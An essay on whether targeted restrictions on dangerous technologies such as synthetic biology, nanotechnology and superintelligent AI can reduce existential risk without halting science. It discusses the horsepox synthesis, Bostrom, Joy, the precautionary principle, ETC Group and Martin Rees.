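# Can restricting particular technologies reduce existential risk without halting science?

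## What is in dispute, and the terms it needs

Some technologies that promise large benefits might also, by accident or misuse, end human civilisation. The usual candidates are biotechnology, artificial intelligence and molecular nanotechnology, an anticipated method of building objects atom by atom. Since about 2000, scientists and philosophers have disagreed over how to respond. Some would halt research in whole fields, while others would continue it under tighter security and share results less openly. Many transhumanists, who want technology to overcome basic human limits such as ageing, take a middle position. They would restrict particular technologies and speed up the development of protective ones. All of them face the question of whether a society can hold back the dangerous parts of science while the rest continues.

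A laboratory case illustrates most of the difficulty. In January 2018, a University of Alberta team with funding from the American company Tonix Pharmaceuticals described how it had rebuilt horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. The team wanted to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. Horsepox does not infect people, but its close relative variola causes smallpox, which killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century before a campaign led by the World Health Organization (WHO) eradicated it. Two members of the team, Noyce and Evans (2018), accepted in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research* that any method able to assemble horsepox could also construct variola.

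Technology of this kind is dual-use, meaning people can use it to do good or serious harm. Imperiale (2018), in *Re-creation of Horsepox Virus*, explained the narrower term "dual use research of concern", which covers work that scientists do for its potential benefit but whose results others could misuse.

The critics doubted the benefit as well as the safety. Koblentz (2018), in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, found the scientific case for a horsepox vaccine weak and the business case weaker. Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, reported that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention would have shared a horsepox strain of its own, so nobody needed to synthesise one. Tonix Pharmaceuticals (2026) still describes the vaccine as pre-clinical and expects a first human trial in 2027. But Noyce and Evans, the Alberta researchers,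 also argued that research on malaria, HIV and viruses re-engineered to attack cancers needs the same tools. That argument does not depend on the smallpox vaccine succeeding.

### Existential and endurable risk

Most of the vocabulary for the larger danger comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) classified risks by scope (the size of the group at risk) and intensity (how badly each member would suffer). This gives six kinds of risk, which he illustrated roughly as follows.

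| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

A risk is endurable if the people affected could recover from the damage or find ways to live with it, however dreadful it is. Bostrom counted a conventional world war, and even a Nazi-style empire lasting ten years, as endurable for humanity as a whole. A terminal risk kills its victims or cripples them permanently. An existential risk is both global and terminal, meaning a risk of human extinction or of the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential.

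Smallpox itself probably would not cause an existential catastrophe. Inglesby warned that an outbreak in today's largely unvaccinated world could become a global catastrophe, but natural smallpox killed about 30 percent of the people who caught it, and humanity lived with it for centuries. The 30 percent figure is from the jurist Richard Posner and appears in *Unprecedented Technological Risks* (2014), a policy brief from the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre. The horsepox work still bears on existential risk because Noyce and Evans concluded that synthetic biology can now probably produce any virus, and a malicious designer would not be limited to diseases found in nature.

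Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, extended the grid's scope to run from one person to all future generations, and described four ways to lose the future. Humanity could die out early. It could survive but never reach "technological maturity", which is roughly the greatest productive power and control over nature feasibly attainable. It could reach maturity in a form that is dismal and beyond repair, or reach it in good shape and ruin its prospects afterwards. One of his examples of permanent stagnation is a stable world regime that blocks further technological change. Because the definition includes lost potential, a permanent worldwide halt to technology would itself be an existential catastrophe, even if nobody died of it.

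Some critics think the definition settles too much in advance. *Democratising Risk* objects that the dominant approach in the field equates existential risk with the loss of vast amounts of value, and that it judges value by utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist standards (longtermism gives great moral weight to the far future). The paper argues that most people do not share these standards. This matters in practice because two people could agree on every probability and still disagree about a permanent ban, if one considers a technological plateau safe and the other considers it a disaster. An argument that halting research would forfeit humanity's potential will not persuade a reader who cares only about extinction.

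No existential catastrophe has happened, so its probability can't be calculated from past frequencies. Bostrom therefore uses subjective probability, the best estimate that present evidence allows. Before the first atomic bomb test, there was some concern that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physics rules this out, but he still counts the test as an existential risk at the time because the people who had to decide could not be sure. His figures for the total risk are also informed guesses. In 2002 he thought it would be misguided to put it below 25 percent, and in 2013 he gave 10 to 20 percent for this century as fairly typical among people who had examined the matter. He also held that a probability of about one percent would be enough to deserve very serious attention, so his case does not depend on the higher figures.

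### Why the usual ways of managing risk fail

Societies have learned much of what they know about safety by studying accidents, such as reactor failures and chemical leaks, and changing the rules afterward. Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* that this method of seeing what happens, limiting the damage and learning from it cannot work for a catastrophe that leaves no survivors. People have to take precautions before the first such catastrophe, and accept the burdens without having seen the disaster they prevent. The argument is sound, but people can still learn from small accidents. A laboratory that contains a minor leak can tighten its procedures, although it cannot learn from minor leaks how often a leak would cause human extinction.

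Incentives make matters worse, because protection from existential risk is a global public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they helped to pay for it. Suppose that a safety measure costs 10 units and is worth 100 to the world. If a country with a twentieth of the world's people paid for it alone, its citizens would gain only 5, so the country would lose by paying, although the world as a whole would come out 90 ahead. Each country therefore does best to wait for the others. Bostrom (2003), in *The Transhumanist FAQ*, gave this free-rider problem as one reason why people have too little selfish motive to make sacrifices for the survival of the species.

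The Future of Humanity Institute named further obstacles. The costs of regulation fall on a few industries, which lobby against it, while the benefits are spread thinly and go unnoticed as long as the rules work. Future generations would benefit greatly but cannot vote. The institute also tried to estimate the monetary value of the neglected protection. It took a gross world product of $70 trillion a year, assumed no growth and applied a 3 percent discount rate, which puts the present value of all future output above $2,000 trillion. It assumed a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over a century, or about 0.1 percent a year. If the catastrophe destroyed a tenth of the value of future output, the expected loss would be at least $200 billion a year. The weakest part of the estimate is the 10 percent figure, which came from the opinions of participants at a 2008 Oxford conference on global risks.

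Ordinary free riding leaves some of the benefit in place. If most countries stop making ozone-destroying chemicals, the ozone layer benefits even if a few cheat. Bostrom contrasted this with self-replicating nanoscale robots that could live off the natural environment, where a single breach could be terminal. With such a technology, one country that refuses can undo the restraint of all the others.

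### Why transhumanists worry about extinction

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome basic human limits such as ageing. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word in 1957, and in 1998 Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, which published *The Transhumanist FAQ*. Bostrom treats the present human species in the FAQ as an early stage of development and looks forward to "posthumans", beings whose basic capacities would radically exceed those of anyone now alive. His formal definition of transhumanism includes studying the dangers of such technologies as well as the case for developing them.

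Transhumanists write a great deal about extinction, partly because they expect the technologies to work. Someone who believes that nanotechnology will one day clear tumours from healthy tissue has little reason to doubt that it could also do enormous harm. They also think there is more to lose. If the future could be as good as they suppose, losing it altogether is far worse than reaching it by a second-best route, and Bostrom concluded that obtaining the benefits at all matters more than obtaining them in their best form. Beard and Torres trace the first wave of existential risk studies as an academic field to an explicitly transhumanist and techno-utopian worldview.

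Other transhumanists were less comfortable with Bostrom's idea of existential risk. A contributor to the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) called it "rather un-transhumanist in spirit" because Bostrom concentrates on preventing the worst and neglects the opportunities radical change might create. Transhumanists therefore have no single position on restricting technology.

### What a restriction can act on

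People who argue about "banning" a technology often mean different things. A halt stops research in a whole field, for a time or for good. The software designer Bill Joy proposed one when he called for an end to research in robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology. A targeted restriction bans, delays or controls something narrower than a field and leaves the surrounding research unrestricted.

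A restriction may cover only a single experiment, a material or a type of equipment. In 2018, American rules required a special review before the federal health department funded experiments that would create new strains of pathogens with pandemic potential, though Inglesby found it unclear whether those rules would have stopped the horsepox synthesis. Variola is an example of a restricted material. Only two official repositories, one in the United States and one in Russia, hold the live virus, and the WHO recommends that nobody else own more than 20 percent of its genome. Requiring a licence for machines that print DNA would restrict equipment.

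A restriction on publication works differently, because the research has already happened. Several scientists and public health experts wrote to the publisher of the horsepox paper asking it not to print the work, but it went ahead after consulting an internal committee. Inglesby considered publication the most important step, because a description of the method can help someone anywhere, while a laboratory accident threatens the people nearby. The controls on variola stocks stayed in force throughout, but they did not stop the information from spreading.

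Finally, a restriction can apply to a particular use of a technology. A country can run nuclear reactors while renouncing nuclear weapons, even though both rely on much of the same knowledge.

Any of these can be a permanent ban or a delay. Canada makes it a crime to possess variola, the virus that causes smallpox, and nobody expects private citizens to be allowed to keep it later. Bostrom described a delay for the assembler, a hypothetical machine that could build a large range of structures with atomic precision. He thought governments would have to limit its uses, with thorough monitoring, until they had deployed reliable defences against the destructive devices it could make, but would not have to ban it. A permanent ban has to keep working as later discoveries make evasion easier, while a delay only has to outlast the period of vulnerability. However, a delay achieves little unless somebody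 uses the time to build the defences.

### The course of the debate and its four questions

Joy opened the modern debate in 2000 with an article in *Wired*, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". In 2002, Bostrom's *Existential Risks* proposed differential technological development, his term for slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially protective ones. The astronomer Martin Rees published *Our Final Hour* in 2003. Soon afterwards, the transhumanist philosopher Max More proposed the proactionary principle, under which anyone who wants a restriction must justify it against the benefits that would be lost.

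Four questions divide these writers, and the horsepox case raises all of them.

One question in dispute is whether anyone can separate dangerous work from the science around it. Researchers rebuilt horsepox using general methods of synthetic biology, so banning those methods would also restrict much research unrelated to smallpox.

One dispute is whether restrictions hold. Inglesby pointed out that a paper rejected by several journals can still be published if just one accepts it. Noyce and Evans reported that the cost of synthesising genes had fallen about 250-fold in ten years.

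One dispute is whether anyone can tell in advance which technologies will protect people and which will endanger them. The Alberta team set out to make a vaccine, but its critics saw an easier way to produce the disease. In *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits*, DiEuliis and Gronvall (2018) used the controversy to examine how hard it is to forecast what a discovery will lead to.

Delaying research can also do harm. Noyce and Evans weighed the danger of their work against the half million people malaria had killed in a single year. Anyone who wants to slow such research has to weigh deaths like those against a risk that the two researchers describe as clear but impossible to quantify.

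## The case for halting whole fields

The argument for a halt starts from the claim that some new technologies are dangerous in a way that earlier weapons were not. Joy (2000) made this claim about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics in *Why the future doesn't need us*. He was then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, and he insisted that he was not a Luddite.

### Joy's premises

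All three technologies can produce things that copy themselves. A bomb explodes once, but one engineered microbe, robot or nanoscale machine can become many. Joy had spent much of his career on computer networks, where runaway copying at worst disables a machine or takes down a network. He expected it to do far more damage in the physical world. He feared that genetic engineering could produce an artificial plague, and that robotics could produce a species of intelligent machines that might replace humanity. He thought the first such machine might be possible by 2030. For nanotechnology, he cited the engineer Eric Drexler, who had imagined tough artificial "bacteria" that could eat almost anything, spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. Specialists call this the gray goo problem, and Joy thought a simple laboratory accident could cause it.

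Joy also expected the new technologies to depend mainly on knowledge and to need neither large facilities nor rare materials. Building a nuclear weapon had required closely guarded information and raw materials that were effectively unavailable, and biological and chemical weapons programmes tended to be large. If so, individuals or small groups could do harm on a scale that previously only states could manage, which he called "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". He added that companies were now doing most of the work, for profit, whereas governments had developed the older weapons in their own laboratories. Each step would look sensible by itself, and the danger would build up without anyone having chosen it.

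Joy thought the breakthrough needed for assemblers was quite likely within twenty years, but that period has passed without one. His premise about biology looks stronger, since the Alberta team rebuilt horsepox from synthetic DNA. But the team had expertise and company funding, so its work does not show that knowledge alone is enough.

Joy next rejected the alternatives to giving up technologies. Some people proposed colonising space, but he doubted that this would help those left on Earth, and he thought our problems might follow the colonists. Drexler had suggested defending the biosphere with a nanotechnological shield that would work like an immune system. Joy replied that such a shield could malfunction and attack the biosphere. He also asserted that shields against robotics and genetic engineering would have side effects at least as dangerous as the original threats.

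This is the weakest step in his argument, because he gave no example for genetic engineering, where the obvious defence is a vaccine. A vaccine doesn't have to be as dangerous as the engineered virus it protects against. The horsepox case gives him some support, since a project to make a vaccine also showed how to assemble a relative of smallpox. But that is a reason to develop vaccines carefully, and it doesn't show that every defence is self-defeating.

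### What he wanted to give up

Joy saw relinquishment as the only realistic choice. He meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of "certain kinds of knowledge". Readers have often taken him to mean giving up all three fields. An early reply, *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, treated his proposal as a call to give up genetic engineering, molecular nanotechnology, robotics and "all associated fields".

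Joy's own wording is less definite. When he discussed enforcement, he wrote of relinquishing "certain" technologies within the three fields. He also thought that golden rice, a crop engineered to contain a source of vitamin A, was probably a good thing if its developers took proper care, which means he did not want to end all genetic engineering. But he never listed the research that would have to stop, so his article is consistent with anything from a few prohibitions to a very wide halt.

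The precedents Joy offered are narrow. The United States unilaterally gave up developing biological weapons. He attributed the decision to the realisation that such weapons take enormous effort to create but others could then copy them easily. International conventions against biological weapons (1972) and chemical weapons (1993) followed. Both conventions restrict a use, and microbiology and chemistry continued under them.

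Joy's account of verification pushes his argument towards halting whole fields. He held that a ban is harder to verify when the forbidden work is harder to tell apart from legitimate work. Verification was fairly easy for nuclear technology in 1945, because civilian and military uses were reasonably separable, instruments could detect radioactivity, and governments could keep weapons research in national laboratories. Joy thought genetics, nanotechnology and robotics do not divide in this way. If he was right, inspectors could not enforce a narrow ban by looking only at suspicious projects. They would have to watch the legitimate work as well, or governments would have to stop enough of it that any remaining activity was a sign of cheating.

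Joy proposed monitoring legitimate work through a system like the one for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale and covering computer networks as well as physical sites. The comparison makes his proposal look better than it is, because the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. He admitted that companies would resist exposing their trade secrets and that people would lose some privacy, and he suggested new intellectual property protections to make the monitoring more acceptable.

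Joy also wanted scientists and engineers to adopt a strong code of conduct, resembling the Hippocratic oath, and to report violations even if they would suffer greatly for it. He supported an appeal by the physicist Hans Bethe, a veteran of the Manhattan Project, for all scientists to stop work on weapons of mass destruction. Joy wrote that he would be morally obliged to stop his own work on software if he came to believe that it made the world more dangerous. Such a code could lead insiders to expose a secret programme that inspectors had missed. It would be less useful against the people Joy worried about most, individuals working alone, because they have no colleagues to report them.

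### Weak and strong precaution

Joy argued from particular dangers. People who want a halt also often appeal to a general rule, the precautionary principle. Its versions differ greatly in what they require.

Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) contains a weak version of the precautionary principle. Where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. The principle does not name any activity that must stop. It also leaves the burden of proof unassigned, so someone who wants a restriction still has to show that the threat is serious and that the measure is cost-effective.

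The strong version of the precautionary principle comes from a meeting at Wingspread, in the United States, in January 1998. The Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), which promotes the principle in North America, convened the meeting. According to SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), the 32 participants agreed that people should take precautionary measures whenever an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", even if science has not fully established cause and effect. They placed the burden of proof on the activity's proponent. This version does not require the harm to be serious or irreversible, or the measures to be cost-effective.

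Suppose a laboratory wants to build a self-copying nanoscale machine, and nobody knows whether it could survive outside the lab. Under the Rio version of the precautionary principle, a government could not use the lack of proof of danger as a reason to delay requiring cheap containment equipment. Under the Wingspread version, the laboratory would have to show that the machine was harmless, and the government should act against the project until it did. Max More's proactionary principle would instead put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict the project.

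Whether the strong version would halt a field depends on what counts as an "activity". A laboratory can sometimes show that one experiment is safe, for example by using an organism that cannot live outside a dish. But nobody could show that every future result of genetics will be harmless, because those results are still unknown. If the activity is a whole field, its proponents can never meet the burden of proof, and a temporary halt becomes permanent. The Wingspread Statement does not specify how broad an activity is, but it does call for an open and democratic process that examines the full range of alternatives, including taking no action.

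### A call for a halt on nanotechnology

The ETC Group, a Canadian organisation that had campaigned on genetically modified crops under an earlier name, applied the strong version to nanotechnology. At the time more than 30 governments had nanoscience programmes, and the group's *The Big Down* (2003) put worldwide spending on basic research at about $4 billion a year. ETC complained that nobody was regulating the resulting products. Officials had not thought new tests were necessary, because many of the products were very small versions of familiar compounds.

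In January 2003 ETC Group called on governments to declare an immediate moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials while they set up a worldwide process for assessing the materials. It also wanted to stop molecular manufacturing, the construction of products molecule by molecule, "even in the laboratory", until society broadly understood the technology and had assessed it. The group cited the precautionary principle for both demands and put the burden of proof on the proponents of a new technology.

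Three months later, ETC Group's *Size Matters!* (2003) widened the proposed moratorium to cover synthetic nanomaterials made in laboratories without safety testing, as well as those already on sale. The group pointed out that some sunscreens for infants contained nanoparticles, and cited two recent studies in which carbon nanotubes, tiny cylinders of carbon, appeared to damage the lungs of mice. This evidence supports testing particular materials but has no bearing on gray goo, which ETC also listed among the technology's dangers.

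Critics often responded to a broader demand than ETC had made. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's *Shutdown of nanotech irresponsible and dangerous, says CRN* (2003) attacked the idea of halting "all research and development into nanotechnology", but basic research on existing materials could have continued under ETC's January proposal. The trade publication Semiconductor Digest (2003) described the demands more accurately, as a shutdown of research and development in molecular manufacturing and a moratorium on commercial production of new nanomaterials. It also reported that nanotechnology officials and observers thought ETC's report raised important questions but made misguided recommendations.

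By mid-2004 ETC noted that officials in Europe and North America had begun to concede that their safety rules might be inadequate. It was still asking for its moratorium, which it now wanted to last until governments adopted "best practices" for research. Governments can meet that condition, and a halt that ends when they adopt laboratory rules is much easier to defend than one that ends when society understands the technology.

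### Sunstein's objection

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) and earlier papers that the strong precautionary principle cannot guide anyone, because it forbids every option. Restrictions carry their own risks. If a government bans a new drug until its makers prove it safe, patients may die waiting. If it bans nuclear power, utilities may burn more coal. A rule against any step that threatens harm to health therefore forbids both the drug and the ban on it, and may forbid doing nothing, since that can threaten harm too.

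ETC's director, Pat Mooney, campaigned for a moratorium on nanotechnology even though he believed the technology could banish hunger, disease and material want, according to *The Smaller the Better* in the libertarian magazine Reason. The article concluded that he was asking to delay those benefits. If a delay leads to deaths, the moratorium is itself an activity that raises threats of harm, and under the Wingspread rule its proponents would have to prove it safe.

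Sunstein argued that the principle is popular because people apply it selectively. They notice some dangers, especially new and vivid ones, and overlook the dangers of precaution. He thought one cause was a mistaken belief that nature is benign, which makes interference look riskier than leaving things alone. A campaigner who sees golden rice, an engineered crop, as a threat may overlook the vitamin deficiency it was meant to treat.

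Defenders of the Wingspread statement could answer that examining all the alternatives already includes considering the harm a restriction would do. This reading is reasonable, but it weakens the principle greatly, because once officials weigh the harm from a ban against the harm from the technology, the burden of proof no longer settles the matter.

The objection does not affect the Rio version, which forbids only a bad reason for delay. The objection also leaves room for a rule limited to catastrophes, and Sunstein himself accepted a principle of that kind. Defenders of precaution then need a way to tell when a danger is so bad that it outweighs the ordinary drawbacks of avoiding it.

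### Gardiner's conditions

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2006), in *A Core Precautionary Principle*, tried to supply this with maximin, a rule for choosing under uncertainty. Under maximin, one chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The numbers in the invented example below show how good each outcome would be.

| Choice | If the technology is safe | If the technology is disastrous |
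|---|---|---|
| Develop it | 100 | −1,000 |
| Hold back | 20 | 20 |

The worst outcome of developing the technology is −1,000 and the worst outcome of holding back is 20, so maximin favours holding back. It would still favour holding back if the chance of disaster were one in a million, even though developing the technology would then give almost 100 on average. The rule is absurd in everyday life, because it would keep people from ever crossing a road to meet a friend.

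Gardiner therefore limited the rule to cases that meet conditions he took mostly from the political philosopher John Rawls. The people deciding must lack reliable probabilities for the outcomes. They must care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees. The options they reject must have possible outcomes they could not accept. Gardiner added that the outcomes considered must be realistic, so that nobody can block a project by inventing a far-fetched disaster. His main example was climate change.

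These conditions remove much of the paralysis, since most decisions about drugs or power stations fail at least one of them. They also help explain why Joy argued that human material needs have a limit and that near-immortality is not the only possible utopia. Both claims support the second condition, because people who can live well without the new technologies lose little by forgoing them.

The second condition is hard to meet for a whole field. People at risk of malaria, for example, would not regard a treatment as a small gain over a tolerable minimum. Joy himself expected genetic engineering to provide treatments for most diseases. People with good health care may find the condition easier to accept than people without it, and maximin does not specify whose view should count.

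A field-wide halt also has a bad worst case. If biologists stopped all work on viruses, a natural pandemic could arrive with no new vaccine against it. The second number for holding back in the table might then also be −1,000, and maximin would no longer favour either choice, which is a smaller form of Sunstein's objection.

The conditions fit narrower activities better. One example is building a machine that could copy itself in the open environment using whatever it found there. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability that it would escape, and the worst outcome is unacceptable. If manufacturers could make the same goods with machines that work only inside a factory, society would lose little by banning the free-living kind. Critics of Joy could still dispute whether the machine is realistic enough to satisfy Gardiner's last condition. If it is, the argument supports stopping work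 on that machine but not on nanotechnology as a whole.

### The argument from ruin

Another reply to Sunstein holds that some losses, such as the extinction of a species, differ in kind from the rest. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, call such losses ruin, an idea they borrowed from probability theory and insurance. A gambler who loses part of his money can keep playing and perhaps win it back, but one who loses everything has to stop.

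Small risks of ruin add up when people repeat them. If each exposure carries a probability *p* of ruin, the chance of ruin at least once in *n* independent exposures is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in 10,000, the total risk is about 0.1 percent after ten exposures, about 63 percent after 10,000, and above 99 percent after 50,000. The argument is that anyone who accepts one such gamble because the risk is small has the same reason to accept the next. Taleb and colleagues concluded that society should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable.

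The calculation is correct for a risk that stays the same, but people may be able to reduce the risk. If each exposure were half as risky as the one before, starting at one in 10,000, the total risk would never exceed two in 10,000, however many exposures there were. The theorem is therefore a strong argument against continuing a dangerous practice indefinitely, but a weaker one against taking a few steps that lead to a safer condition.

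The paper also makes an argument that applies to a single gamble. Ruin lasts forever, so the loss is effectively infinite. Even a tiny chance of it outweighs any finite gain, and cost-benefit analysis no longer works. But if losing the future is infinitely bad, then anything that makes survival more likely is infinitely valuable, so the gains from technology are not always finite either. A vaccine programme that slightly lowered the chance of extinction would be worth any price. And if a halt carries any chance of ruin itself, both options have an infinite expected loss, which leaves no way to choose between them.

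Taleb and his co-authors avoid some of these difficulties by applying the principle only to harm that could spread through a whole system. Crossing a road is dangerous, but one pedestrian's death does not cause others, so the total for a population stays predictable. When harm spreads through connected systems, as in a pandemic or a financial crash, one enormous event can account for most of the total. Taleb and his co-authors answer the charge of paralysis by leaving other dangers to ordinary risk management.

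The paper applies the precautionary principle fairly narrowly. It excludes vaccination, and antibiotics as long as their use stays local. It recommends cost-benefit analysis for small-scale nuclear power, because experts have studied the dangers and the damage stays regional, but applies the precautionary principle to large-scale nuclear power. It calls for severe limits on genetically modified crops, because the plants can spread and interbreed with wild relatives, and because farmers sow the same few varieties over vast areas. It argues that no amount of experience without a disaster shows that the next release is safe.

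Several of these judgements are open to dispute. "The Precautionary Principle" objects even to golden rice, on the ground that fortified food is an alternative and the crop's risks are largely unknown. Joy was willing to accept golden rice, though he too held that some technologies could destroy everything and that caution should come first. The mathematics cannot settle this disagreement, because it applies only once somebody has decided that ruin is a genuine possibility. For crops, that decision rests on contested claims about how plants spread and how ecosystems respond.

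Even if the argument is right about crops, it does not support a halt to genetics. It favours trial and error in which mistakes stay small and people learn from them. Studying a modified plant in a sealed greenhouse fits that description, but sowing it across a continent does not. The argument therefore supports restrictions only from the point where harm could spread without limit, which for most genetics comes after the laboratory work.

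Self-replicating things may pose a risk of ruin earlier, while they are still in the laboratory. A highly contagious virus could escape and spread around the world, and Joy expected the same of a replicating assembler. In these cases the ruin argument can justify stopping an experiment. But it applies only to agents that spread easily and kill widely, and work on these is a small part of virology or nanotechnology. To extend the argument to a whole field, one would have to show that ordinary work in the field tends to produce such agents or that nobody can separate ordinary work from work that does.

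Taleb and colleagues also doubt that people can protect themselves by adding technology. They warn that a measure against one danger may create another through indirect effects, and would rather remove the source of the threat. Their view agrees with Joy's suspicion of shields and counts against plans to speed up protective inventions.

### More recent calls

Most current calls for a halt target something narrower than a field. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would greatly outperform all humans at almost every mental task. The prohibition would last until there was strong public support for development and broad scientific agreement that it could proceed safely and controllably. As at Wingspread, the burden of proof falls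 on the proponents, and the signatories' concerns included human extinction. But the prohibition would leave other AI research lawful. Similarly, biologists who have warned against mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules, want to prevent its creation without halting the rest of synthetic biology.

The prohibition on superintelligence covers a result rather than a method. To enforce it, a regulator would have to judge in advance which research was likely to produce superintelligence. The same research might also improve AI systems that the signatories would allow.

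## Rees's case for security and secrecy

Commentators often group Martin Rees with those who want a halt, because he shares Joy's fear that technology will let individuals do enormous harm. When his book *Our Final Hour* (*Our Final Century* in Britain) came out, spamania (2003) wrote in *Top Physicist Advocates Scientific Self-Censorship*, a post on the technology site Slashdot, that the book advocated restricting research in certain fields. Some later summaries credit Rees with a plan to regulate parts of science worldwide and control access to the results.

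Rees's own account was more tentative. He told Braiker in *The End Is Nigh, Maybe*, a Newsweek interview, that the book considers going slow in some areas of science and concludes that this is "probably not feasible and not even desirable". Universe Today's *Book Review* also found no call to slow science down, and criticised the book for offering few solutions of any kind. According to the trade magazine Publishers Weekly, Rees asked whether scientists have a duty to give up some research, and even to restrict the sharing of information that could reach the wrong hands. So in 2003 he rejected a halt but took narrower limits seriously, without working them out in detail.

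In an interview for Vision's *Our Fragile Future*, Rees gave two reasons for rejecting a halt. First, scientists cannot predict how others will apply their work, and the same discovery can have benign and harmful uses, so society cannot avoid the risks without also giving up the benefits. Second, even where people agree that an application is dangerous, a rule against it is very hard to enforce worldwide. He hoped instead for pressure to steer technology towards environmentally benign uses and to "underplay" the most threatening kinds. This is close to the policy Bostrom had proposed a year earlier.

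In *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker*, an essay with the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, Rees (2021) later saw a case for more definite measures, namely tighter security and independent monitoring at laboratories that study lethal pathogens. The essay also discusses the horsepox paper, which critics thought should have stayed unpublished, and describes it as surely "dangerous knowledge", if there is such a thing.

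Rees's doubts about enforcement also count against his own proposals. If nobody can enforce a worldwide ban, nobody can enforce worldwide rules on laboratory safety or publication either. Safety rules still help if only some laboratories follow them, because each laboratory that improves its containment lowers the chance of an escape from its own building. Secrecy is more fragile, since a single publication anywhere can end it.

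### Error as well as terror

Rees (2003), in *A planet on the brink of oblivion*, imagined "millions of independent fingers on the button of a doomsday machine". One person's irrationality or mistake could then kill everyone. He thought this situation might be too unstable ever to arise, like a very tall house of cards. But he expected that, long before that point, millions of people would be able to cause events as bad as the worst terrorist attacks of the time. Media coverage would magnify the effect of each one, as would the knowledge that nobody could prevent the next, until society "corrodes and regresses".

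The argument depends on numbers of people, and the formula for repeated exposures to ruin applies to it, with people in place of exposures. Suppose that everyone who has the means to cause a catastrophe has an independent chance *q*, equal to one in a million, of doing so in a given year, on purpose or by accident. If a thousand people have the means, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year is about 0.1 percent. If a million people have the means, it is about 63 percent, although nobody has become more malicious or more careless. (These figures are invented.)

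Pinker's reply concerned *q*. He argued that very few people want senseless destruction, and that only a fraction of those have the knowledge, intelligence and discipline to engineer a dangerous microbe. Real plots also tend to fail because of mishaps, defections and surveillance. If only one in a hundred of the catastrophes in the example actually happened, the yearly chance of a catastrophe would fall from 63 percent to about 1 percent. Rees answered that even one success is too many if the damage spreads worldwide.

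The anthrax letters of 2001 give each man some support. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an American army biodefence researcher, who died before any trial. If he was, the attacker was a lone expert of the kind Rees feared, but the letters killed five people, not millions. The attacks also led to tighter rules. *Biosecurity, Biosafety, and Dual Use*, a chapter in a book that Rees co-edited, describes a major change in regulation across several American federal agencies in the following decade.

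Pinker's reply is much weaker against the risk of error. Accidents require no malice, and skilled scientists with good equipment are the people most able to cause a serious one. Rees and Pinker cited Britain's 2007 foot-and-mouth outbreak, which began with a leak from the Pirbright laboratory site in Surrey. *Our Final Hour* also considers accidents outside biology, such as high-energy physics experiments that might go wrong in exotic ways. Secrecy does little to prevent such accidents, since the people who cause them already know how to do the work. Better containment and outside monitoring address them directly.

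### What the 50 percent figure refers to

Rees is best known for a probability of about 50 percent, which many reports treat as a probability of extinction, including The National's *Coronavirus recipe for instability says futurist who predicted extinction event*. But the estimate in his book is about the survival of civilisation. Tickell's 2003 review, *A darker future for our pale blue dot*, quotes Rees as putting the odds at no better than even that "our present civilisation" will last to the end of the century.

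Rees explained to Vision that he meant a 50 percent chance of a setback to civilisation as bad as a catastrophic nuclear war, and that he thought it unlikely that everyone would die. He told Braiker the same, and added that he would make a similar assessment on the nuclear threat alone. The book's titles may have encouraged the misreading. In a lecture printed in New Statesman (2014), Rees recalled that he had called the book *Our Final Century?*, but his British publisher deleted the question mark and the Americans changed "Century" to "Hour".

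A setback on that scale could kill a large part of humanity and still be endurable in Bostrom's sense, if the survivors eventually recovered. Rees's 50 percent and Bostrom's 10 to 20 percent therefore estimate different things and cannot be compared directly. Rees's figure also does not measure the danger from new technology. If nuclear weapons alone would justify it, it does not show how much risk restricting biotechnology would remove. The figure is also Rees's personal judgement, not the result of a model.

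### His later views

Physics Today's *Martin Rees* (2006) reports that Rees, then president of the Royal Society, argued in the Guardian that scientists should forgo risky or unethical experiments and resist dangerous applications of their work. He admired the physicists who had built the atomic bomb and then campaigned for arms control. Molecular biologists had voluntarily held back from some genetic experiments in the 1970s, around the time of their Asilomar conference, but Rees thought such restraint would be harder to repeat because the research community had grown and commercial competition had increased. He thought that if one country imposed rules alone, its most dynamic researchers would move to a more permissive one, as he believed was already happening with stem cells.

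In his 2014 lecture, Rees returned to the book's theme, contrasting natural hazards with those that humans create, and said that the second kind now posed a far greater threat. In 2021 he still compared rules on biotechnology to drug and tax laws, which no government manages to enforce everywhere, and warned of a risk that someone, somewhere, will do whatever can be done.

In *Cosmic Thinker Worries about Ends of Science and Humanity*, the science writer John Horgan describes an email exchange in which Rees discussed the strain that a growing population puts on the environment, with the danger of climate change and mass extinctions. To reduce "these risks", Rees wrote, "we don't need to put the brakes on technology", and he called for faster use of zero-carbon energy. People sometimes quote him as saying that technology needs no brakes, but he was making a case for clean power, and the remark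 is compatible with guarding a virus laboratory or withholding a paper.

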